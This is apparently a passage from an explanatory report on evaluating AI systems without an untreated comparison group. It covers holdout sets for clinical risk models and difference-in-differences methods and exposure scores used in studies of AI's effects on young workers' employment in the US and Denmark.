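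Apparent errors are therefore ambiguous. If a model predicts a rate of 40% and the records show 20%, the treatment may have worked, or the illness may have become less common. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated models that stayed equally accurate while more and more doctors acted on them. When a model raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, its measured sensitivity was off by about 40%, and the measured share of its alerts that were correct was off by about 65%.

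Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 40 of the flagged patients and 20 of the other 900 would fall ill. Treating the flagged patients prevents 20 of those 40 cases.

| Measure | True value | Value in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who fall ill | 40% | 20% |
| Cases that the model flags | 67% | 50% |
| Unflagged patients who stay well | 98% | 98% |

The last row is the same in both columns because the model changed nothing for patients it did not flag. A hospital that looked only at the first two rows might replace a model that was working well.

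### Holding some people out

The most direct remedy is to observe outcomes in a holdout set, a randomly chosen group of people whom the organisation handles without the AI system. In the kidney example, doctors would treat these patients without seeing their scores. If 40% of the held-out patients of this type have kidney failure, the old prediction is still right and the treatment is working. If only 20% do, the risk has fallen. Developers can also train the next model only on data from the held-out patients.

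Patients who received a score but no treatment are not enough to estimate the untreated risk. Doctors probably left them untreated because they seemed healthier than their scores suggested, so their outcomes would make that risk look too low.

The larger the holdout set, the more accurate the next model will be, but the more people go without the current one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues set these costs against each other. Out of N people, n are held out, at a cost of k each. The other N − n get a model trained on those n people. If a model trained on unlimited data would leave a cost of c per person, and a limited sample adds a/n, then

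total cost = k × n + (a/n + c) × (N − n)

which is the same as

total cost = cN − a + (k − c) × n + aN/n

Only the last two terms depend on n. One grows with the size of the holdout set and the other shrinks, and their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. That gives

best n = √(aN / (k − c))

With N = 100,000, a = 10 and k − c = 0.1, the best size is the square root of 10 million, or about 3,160 people. The next table counts only the bad outcomes that would not happen with a perfectly trained model.

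| People held out | Caused by withholding the model | Caused by inaccurate scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 990 | 1,090 |
| 3,160 | 316 | 306 | 622 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 90 | 1,090 |

The size of the holdout set grows with the square root of the population, so a population 100 times larger needs a holdout set only 10 times larger. For 10 million people, the set would be about 31,600 people, or 0.3% of the population, compared with 3.2% for 100,000 people. Large health systems and national lenders can therefore protect their baseline by holding out a much smaller share of people than a single clinic can.

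Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied the method to a score that helps doctors decide which pregnant women should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure. For a population with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a new model every five years, one of their two methods put the best holdout size at 10,271 of 400,000 women and the other at 13,313. The expected number of cases over five years was almost the same for both sizes (8,172 and 8,164), so the exact holdout size hardly matters near the best value. They had no access to the original patient data and estimated the accuracy of future models from synthetic data.

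### The objection to withholding

In the example with 100,000 people, 316 people in the held-out group suffer harm that the hospital could have prevented, and the better model comes too late to help them. Ansari and colleagues add that the objection grows stronger with time, because once doctors rely on a system and its use becomes the standard of care, patients without a score may be in danger or get less than their share of attention.

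Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that refusing to hold anybody out spreads the harm instead of avoiding it, because everyone then gets scores from an outdated or biased model. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the avoidable harm from the alternatives grows in proportion to the population, while that from well-chosen holdout sets grows more slowly. Their pre-eclampsia figures imply between 15 and 35 extra cases among the 10,271 women, compared with more than 8,000 cases in total. The argument is good when the harm to each held-out person is that small, but bad for a system whose absence could easily kill someone. They also accept that some hospitals will have to use a less accurate score.

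Holdout sets are also vulnerable to control contamination, because doctors who see scores for most of their patients may learn which features raise the scores and apply this knowledge to the rest. Giving the held-out patients to separate doctors would prevent this. But if those doctors used the system last year and are out of practice without it, their patients' outcomes still won't show how patients fared before the system arrived.

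### Randomising only where the choice is close

A hospital can limit the harm by randomising only near the decision threshold. If doctors normally treat patients with scores above 30%, the hospital could assign treatment at random to those between 25% and 35%, for whom the advantages and disadvantages are roughly equal. Nobody at very high risk would go untreated. However, the results would show the untreated risk only for patients in that band, which would still exclude the kidney patients at 40%.

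*Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* proposes a version without random assignment and tests it in simulations (2025) with a model of cardiovascular risk. Patients who score just below and just above the treatment threshold, say 29% and 31%, should be very similar, but only the second group gets the treatment. If 30% of the first group and 15% of the second fall ill, the treatment probably halves the risk near the threshold. The design allows the model to keep learning, so a patient who scores 31% in March might score 28% with June's model. Hospitals therefore need to save the score and threshold that applied on the day of each decision.

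### Introducing the system in stages

A health service that can't install a system everywhere at once can choose at random which hospitals get it first. The hospitals still waiting act as a holdout set, and no doctor has to withhold a score that is available elsewhere in the same hospital. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend randomising whole units, hospitals or teams in this way, but warn that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

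The period before installation is also the last easy chance to collect training data that the AI system hasn't influenced. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* is a randomised trial of a model for ambulance dispatchers. The researchers trained the model on calls from 2019 until the month before they introduced it, so none of those outcomes could reflect its advice. They could train later versions on the trial's control group, but once every dispatcher has the model, any new outcome could reflect its advice.

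### Recording the treatment

If nobody is willing to withhold the system, researchers can try to estimate what would have happened without it. The simplest way is to record who got treatment and include that in the model. But doctors treat the sickest patients most, so in ordinary records treatment often goes together with bad outcomes. In a model trained on such records, treatment may appear to raise the risk.

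Causal models are meant to separate the effect of a treatment from the reasons for giving it. Balcarcel and colleagues favour models that predict a patient's risk under each treatment option, such as 40% without a drug and 20% with it. Doctors could see both figures, so a successful treatment would no longer look like a mistaken prediction. Ansari and colleagues use the same reasoning to correct measures of accuracy. In the example with 100 flagged patients, if researchers know that treatment prevented 20 cases, they can add these to the 20 on record and recover the true figure of 40%. In Ansari and colleagues' simulations, the corrected estimates were close to the true values.

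The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect. If researchers believed that the treatment had prevented 10 cases instead of 20, they would put the flagged patients' risk at 30%. A randomised trial can provide a reliable estimate, and the hospital does not need to repeat the trial whenever the model changes, as long as the treatment keeps working equally well. Without a trial, researchers must assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the doctor's decision and the outcome. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues doubt that this assumption is realistic in medicine, finance or law, where it is hard to tell how much a score contributed to a decision even when the decision is on record.

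## Jobs and productivity when no group is untouched

Nobody can withhold AI from a random half of a country's workers, as a hospital can withhold a risk score from a few thousand patients. Economists who study jobs and pay have to use existing differences, such as those between firms that adopted AI and firms that did not.

### Comparing changes instead of levels

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* that Danish workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar workers who neither used chatbots nor were encouraged to. The gap existed before ChatGPT, so chatbots cannot have caused it.

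Difference-in-differences, the method behind the study of Chinese pupils' exam scores, removes such gaps by comparing changes. If users' pay rises by 5% and non-users' by 4%, the estimated effect of AI is one percentage point, even if users earned much more to begin with. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without AI both groups' pay would have grown at the same rate. Researchers can check whether it did so before AI arrived, but the trends could still have diverged afterwards for other reasons. US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, for example, and firms that depend on borrowing might have cut jobs even without chatbots.

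To use this method, researchers need to know who uses AI, and most employment records lack that information. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, had payroll data on millions of Americans, but the firms were anonymous, so they could not find out which ones used AI. They did know each worker's occupation, so, like many economists, they compared occupations in which AI could do a lot of the work with those in which it could do less. This comparison also avoids relying on people's choice to use AI, but hardly any occupation can serve as an untreated group.

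### How exposure scores work

Eloundou and colleagues published a widely used exposure score in *Science* in 2024. It starts from O*NET, a US government database that divides occupations into tasks. For each task, people or GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time needed. In the version that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use, a task counts fully if a chatbot alone could save that much time, and half if it would also need other software. If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, and a chatbot could do this for four of them on its own and four more with other software, the occupation's score is (4 + 4 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.6.

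This measures what AI could do rather than what people use it for. Massenkoff and McCrory, economists at Anthropic, therefore built a score that also accounts for how people use Claude. According to *The Entry-Level Signal*, AI could in theory help with 94% of computer and maths tasks but covered only 33% in practice. However, a score based on one company's chatbot will understate the exposure of occupations whose members prefer a competitor's product.

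Even a perfect measure of AI use would not predict employment. If AI halves the time a lawyer needs for a contract, law firms may hire fewer lawyers, or clients may order more contracts. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* notes that studies based on exposure scores have found positive, negative and neutral effects on employment, which is unsurprising because they calculate the scores so differently.

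### The missing intercept

If AI lowers employment by 6% in high-exposure jobs and by 2% in low-exposure jobs, a difference-in-differences comparison of the two groups gives 4 percentage points, which is not the effect on either group.

If the two groups' exposure scores are 0.9 and 0.3, and the effect is proportional to exposure, a researcher can recover the true job losses. Dividing the 4-point gap by the 0.6 difference in exposure gives 6.7 points per unit of exposure, or losses of 6% at 0.9 and 2% at 0.3. But the effect may not be proportional. If AI eliminated 4% of jobs in occupations with scores above 0.5 and none in the rest, the gap would still be 4 points, and the same calculation would wrongly give 6% and 2%.

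AI may also affect every job regardless of its score. For example, spending on data centres can raise demand throughout the economy. The table adds a common effect to the original figures.

| Common effect of AI on all jobs | High-exposure jobs | Low-exposure jobs | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −6% | −2% | 4 points |
| Raises employment by 3 points | −3% | +1% | 4 points |
| Lowers employment by 3 points | −9% | −5% | 4 points |

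When economists compare jobs that are more and less exposed to AI, any effect AI has on all jobs equally cancels out. They call this common effect the "missing intercept". If they plot the change in employment against exposure and fit a line, the slope shows how much more employment changes in more exposed jobs. The intercept, where exposure is zero, combines AI's common effect with everything else that affected employment over the same period, and economists cannot separate the two with these data. A government needs to know both the common effect and the slope to work out how many jobs AI has created or destroyed.

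Interference between the groups can distort the gap between them. Suppose one of two equally large firms uses AI to win customers from the other, so that employment rises by 3% at the first and falls by 3% at the second. A difference-in-differences estimate would show that AI raised employment by 6%, although the two firms together employ as many people as before.

### When early adopters serve as the control group

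If every firm eventually adopts AI, researchers may compare late adopters with early ones, but only some of these comparisons are fair. *Difference-in-Differences Methodology* (2019) explains that when a dataset has no untreated group, the standard regression relies entirely on comparisons between earlier and later adopters.

Suppose AI raises a firm's output by 5% in the first year and by another 10% in the second, as staff learn to use it. Firm A adopts it at the start of 2024 and firm B at the start of 2025. In 2024, A gains 5% and B gains nothing, so comparing the two firms gives the right estimate for A's first year. In 2025, B gains 5% and A gains 10%. Using A as the control group for B would then suggest that AI lowers output by 5%, although it raised output at both firms.

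The 2025 comparison would be valid only if A's benefit had stopped changing. *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* (2021) points out that parallel trends do not guarantee this. The assumption is especially poor for AI, because both the tools and their users improve. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), a study of the code editor Cursor, predicted stronger effects for projects that adopted it later.

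In newer methods, the only controls are firms that have not yet adopted AI. That makes the comparisons fair but limits how long they can continue. Researchers cannot estimate a treatment's effect in any period when every region or firm has it, as *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) shows with an example of three regions. The method would therefore fail first for the latest AI models.

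### Estimators for data without an untreated group

Clément de Chaisemartin, Xavier D'Haultfœuille and several co-authors have studied what economists can still estimate when everybody has some of the treatment. In *Fuzzy Differences-in-Differences* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, 2015), the treatment spreads faster in one group than in another. The usual estimate divides the gap in outcomes by the gap in take-up. If AI use rises by 30 percentage points in one industry and 10 in another, and every new user becomes 10% more productive, average productivity rises by 3% and 1%. Dividing the 2-point gap in productivity by the 20-point gap in take-up gives the correct 10%. But if AI helps only in the first industry, the productivity gap is 3 points and the estimate is 15%, which is more than anybody gained. The paper's alternative estimators make no assumption about how effects vary, but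 they require a control group in which the share of AI users stays constant.

de Chaisemartin, Ciccia and colleagues (2024), in *Two-way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences in Heterogeneous Adoption Designs without Stayers*, cover the case closest to the exposure studies. Nobody has the treatment at first, and later everybody has at least a little. A standard regression can get even the direction wrong here. If AI lowers employment by 3% in highly exposed jobs and by 4% in less exposed ones, the regression suggests that exposure protects jobs. Another paper, *Difference-in-Differences for Continuous Treatments and Instruments with Stayers* (de Chaisemartin, D'Haultfœuille and colleagues, 2022), deals with groups that already differ at the start.

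| Method | What it needs | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Use almost untreated groups as controls | Some groups with exposure close to zero | The average effect per unit of exposure |
| Test for a straight line, then run the standard regression | Groups close to zero and at least three levels of exposure | The same average, usually more precisely |
| Calculate bounds | A limit on how large the effect could be | A range of possible effects |
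| Compare groups that start at the same level | Some groups whose AI use then stays the same | The effect of using more AI than before |

All four also need some version of parallel trends. To illustrate the use of almost untreated controls, suppose employment rises by 1% on average across all occupations and by 4% in those with almost no exposure. If average exposure is 0.5, the effect per unit of exposure is (1 − 4) / 0.5, or −6%.

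The occupations with almost no exposure to AI are mostly manual, and employment of roofers and programmers probably would not have moved in parallel without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that construction jobs are unusually sensitive to interest rates, and that graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in their least exposed fifth. Comparing occupations by exposure also assumes that a group's outcome depends only on its own exposure. If AI changes the demand for new roofs, it affects roofers too, and the comparison misses any effect common to both groups.

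The straight-line test checks whether employment changes in proportion to exposure. It needs groups at three or more levels of exposure, because a straight line fits any two points. Without groups whose exposure is close to zero, passing the test proves little, since the results would still form a straight line if AI also had an equal effect on every group.

Bounds can be too wide to use. de Chaisemartin and colleagues tried to bound the effect of a new Russian television channel on voting. The channel reached at least 28% of people in every region, so no region was close to untreated, and the range of estimates was uninformative even when they assumed tight limits on the possible effect.

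As AI use spreads, the best way to measure its effects may be to compare groups that start at the same level of use. Among firms where 30% of staff used AI last year, researchers could compare those that reached 60% this year with those still at 30%. The difference shows what the extra use did, but not how the firms would have done without AI. In its basic form, the method also assumes that past use has no lasting effect, which is doubtful if using AI changes people's skills. In a study of US petrol taxes, estimators that allowed for effects from past taxes, no matter how old, had margins of error about ten times larger.

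### Young workers in exposed American jobs

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from the payroll company ADP. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They sorted occupations into fifths by exposure to AI.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). In the data up to July 2025, the shortfall was 15%. The shortfall came from reduced hiring rather than more departures. Older workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4%.

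The 19% shortfall assumes that AI did not affect growth in less exposed jobs. Some of that growth may be young people who could not find an exposed job. Of every 100 young workers in November 2022, about 57 were in the two most exposed fifths of jobs and about 43 were in the rest. By June 2026, the first number had fallen to about 51 and the second had risen to about 47. If two of those 47 would have been in exposed jobs without AI, the less exposed jobs would have grown by only about 5%, and the shortfall would be between 15% and 16%.

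A more common criticism is that something other than AI hurt these jobs. Frank and colleagues, whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, found that exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT. In a sample going back to 2018, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs rose sharply during the pandemic relative to the least exposed fifth, then returned to its earlier relative level by November 2022. It has since fallen about 17 percentage points below that level. If this were only the end of a pandemic boom, the fall should have stopped in 2022.

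The next table compares the most and least exposed fifths in the longer sample, with adjustments for other differences between the occupations.

| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Working from home | −15.2 points |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the gap, although the measure of sensitivity to rates uses data from before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries. Adjusting for education halves the gap, and with all three adjustments it is no longer statistically significant. If the pandemic damaged recent graduates' education, employers may be avoiding them for reasons unrelated to AI, and the smaller gap is the better estimate of AI's effect. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities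 teach, adjusting for education removes part of that effect.

Researchers disagree more about whether working from home explains the apparent effect of AI on junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that it explains much of the effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis as closely as the ADP data allowed and got the opposite result, so the disagreement seems to come mainly from the difference in data.

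The ADP sample also differs from the country as a whole because it contains few very small firms and, in its main version, only firms that survived the whole period. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points, and could be zero, in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services (23.1 and 21.3 points). They disagree most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs growing faster. A change in how the Census Bureau weights survey answers may explain some of the disagreement, but it would still be rash to apply the 19% to all young Americans.

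Comparing jobs within the same firm removes any shock that hits the whole firm, but the evidence from this comparison has weakened. In August 2025, the estimated decline in the most exposed fifth of jobs was about 11%. With corrected occupation codes and newer data, it is about 5%, which could be chance. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth has held up, at about 12%.

The best evidence that AI is involved is that young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly use Claude to do tasks for them, with no similar pattern where they mainly use it to help with their own work. Interest rates and remote work would not obviously produce this difference. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still call their findings descriptive rather than causal, which is fair, because a general hiring slowdown would also hurt people entering office jobs more than people who already have them.

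### Users and non-users in Denmark

In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces about their use of AI chatbots. The workers were in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software developers, teachers and office clerks. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They then compared chatbot users with non-users in the same occupation, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that did not.

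Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found no effect on earnings or hours and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. They also found no effect among daily users or people who said they saved more than an hour a day. Chatbot users were more likely to change occupation, but too few did so to affect the average.

Young Danes' employment in occupations exposed to AI has also declined. But workplaces that encourage chatbots did not cut young workers' jobs more than other workplaces did, so firms that adopted AI do not seem to have driven the decline.

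Where employers offered no encouragement, training or chatbot of their own, 41% of workers had still used a chatbot for work, compared with 76% where employers encouraged it but offered neither training nor a chatbot. If the effect depends on whether people use chatbots at all, this 35-point gap means that a 2% limit on the effect of encouragement allows an effect of nearly 6% from use itself (2 / 0.35). People who never use chatbots can also be affected. Among teachers who had never used one, 10% said that chatbots had given them new work, mostly dealing with pupils' use of AI.

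Humlum and Vestergaard argue that the missing intercept is small. The 11 occupations kept a steady 20% share of all hours and earnings in Denmark, which makes a large effect on whole occupations unlikely, though young workers within them could still have lost out. Their economic model also implies that firms adopting AI affect other firms only if the adopters' own pay or employment changes, and neither did. This reasoning fails if firms respond to AI before they adopt it, for example by hiring no trainees because they expect AI to do the work next year. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that such early responses would push their estimates towards zero.

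### Why the two studies can both be right

The American study compares occupations, while the Danish one compares adopters and non-adopters within occupations, so the same event can show up in one comparison and not in the other.

| What happened to young workers | More exposed compared with less exposed jobs | Adopters compared with non-adopters in the same occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that adopted AI hired fewer | Gap | Gap |
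| All firms in exposed occupations hired fewer because they expected AI to do the work | Gap | No gap |
| Exposed occupations slumped for reasons unrelated to AI | Gap | No gap |

Denmark has the pattern in the last two rows. This is evidence against the first explanation, at least up to 2024, but it does not show whether firms were anticipating AI or responding to something else. Data on firms' plans would help, such as whether managers cited AI when they cancelled trainee posts.

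The Danish records also end earlier, in December 2024, while the American ones run to June 2026, by which time AI systems could do much more. A Danish study with data from 2026 might find a gap between adopters and non-adopters that was not there before.

Other studies from 2026 have mostly found small effects. *Labor market impacts* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among exposed workers, but tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young people. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over three years. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) cites a US Census Bureau survey that ended in February 2026, in which 95.7% of businesses said that AI had not changed their employment in the past six months,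 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease.

Surveys of employers replace the control group with the employers' own guesses, because executives don't know how many people they would have employed without AI. They are even less likely to know whether they lost customers because a competitor used AI. The executives in the four-country survey expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years. Even if they are right, a study as precise as the Danish one could miss an effect that small.

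### Phased rollouts inside firms

An employer that introduces AI to one team at a time knows who had it and when. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) used such a rollout in *Generative AI at Work*, a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents. An AI assistant suggested replies during customer chats, and agents who did not yet have it served as the comparison group. With the assistant, agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour, and less experienced agents gained the most.

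The rollout began before ChatGPT existed, so agents still waiting for the tool had little other AI to use. In a similar study today, many waiting agents would use their own chatbot or copy colleagues who already had the new tool, so the tool's effect would look smaller.

If managers give AI to their most promising teams first, those teams might improve faster even without it. A firm can avoid this problem by drawing lots for the rollout order, as a health service can when it installs a risk score hospital by hospital. Making a few randomly chosen teams wait a year would also show whether the benefit grows, which a firm can't learn if the last team gets AI after a month.

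Comparing teams during a software rollout measures the effect on productivity better than the effect on jobs. If customer service agents resolve 15% more problems and the number of problems stays the same, the firm needs 13% fewer agents (1 / 1.15 = 0.87). If better service attracts more customers, the firm may need more agents. And if the firm stops hiring for every team as soon as it buys the software, comparing teams with and without the software will not reveal the hiring freeze, because an effect shared by all teams cancels out (the missing intercept problem, here within one firm).

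### Firms that still do without AI

About three-quarters of American businesses still say they don't use AI, so they could serve as a comparison group. In the Census Bureau's survey for 21 September to 4 October 2026, 24.6% said they had used it in the previous two weeks, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

These three-quarters are not a random sample of firms, though. In the October figures, 40.7% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, a larger share than in any smaller size group (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that the 18% of firms using AI around the start of the year accounted for 32% of employment. National data in the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* show that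 use is highest in information, professional services, education and finance, and lower in agriculture, transport and construction. Yotzov and colleagues found that firms using AI are also younger and more productive, and such firms might have grown faster even without AI.

Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing firms of similar size, age and past growth in the same industry. This looked feasible in Denmark. Within an occupation, the characteristics Humlum and Vestergaard could observe explained only 1.3% of the variation in whether employers encouraged chatbots, so many similar firms had made different choices. But firms can differ in ways that aren't recorded, such as how ambitious their managers are.

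It is also unclear which firms are non-adopters. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, about twice the Census share. Some businesses may pay for subscriptions that nobody uses, while others that say they don't use AI may have staff who use free chatbots. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compared surveys from late 2025 in which about 18% of firms but 41% of individuals reported using AI for work. Part of the difference is explained by large firms employing more people each, but some of the individuals who reported using AI probably worked for firms counted as non-adopters.

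In November 2025, the Census Bureau broadened its question from AI use in producing goods or services to AI use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). The reported share of firms using AI jumped from about 10% to about 18%. A researcher who overlooked the change would count many existing users as new adopters and treat their earlier years of AI use as years without it.
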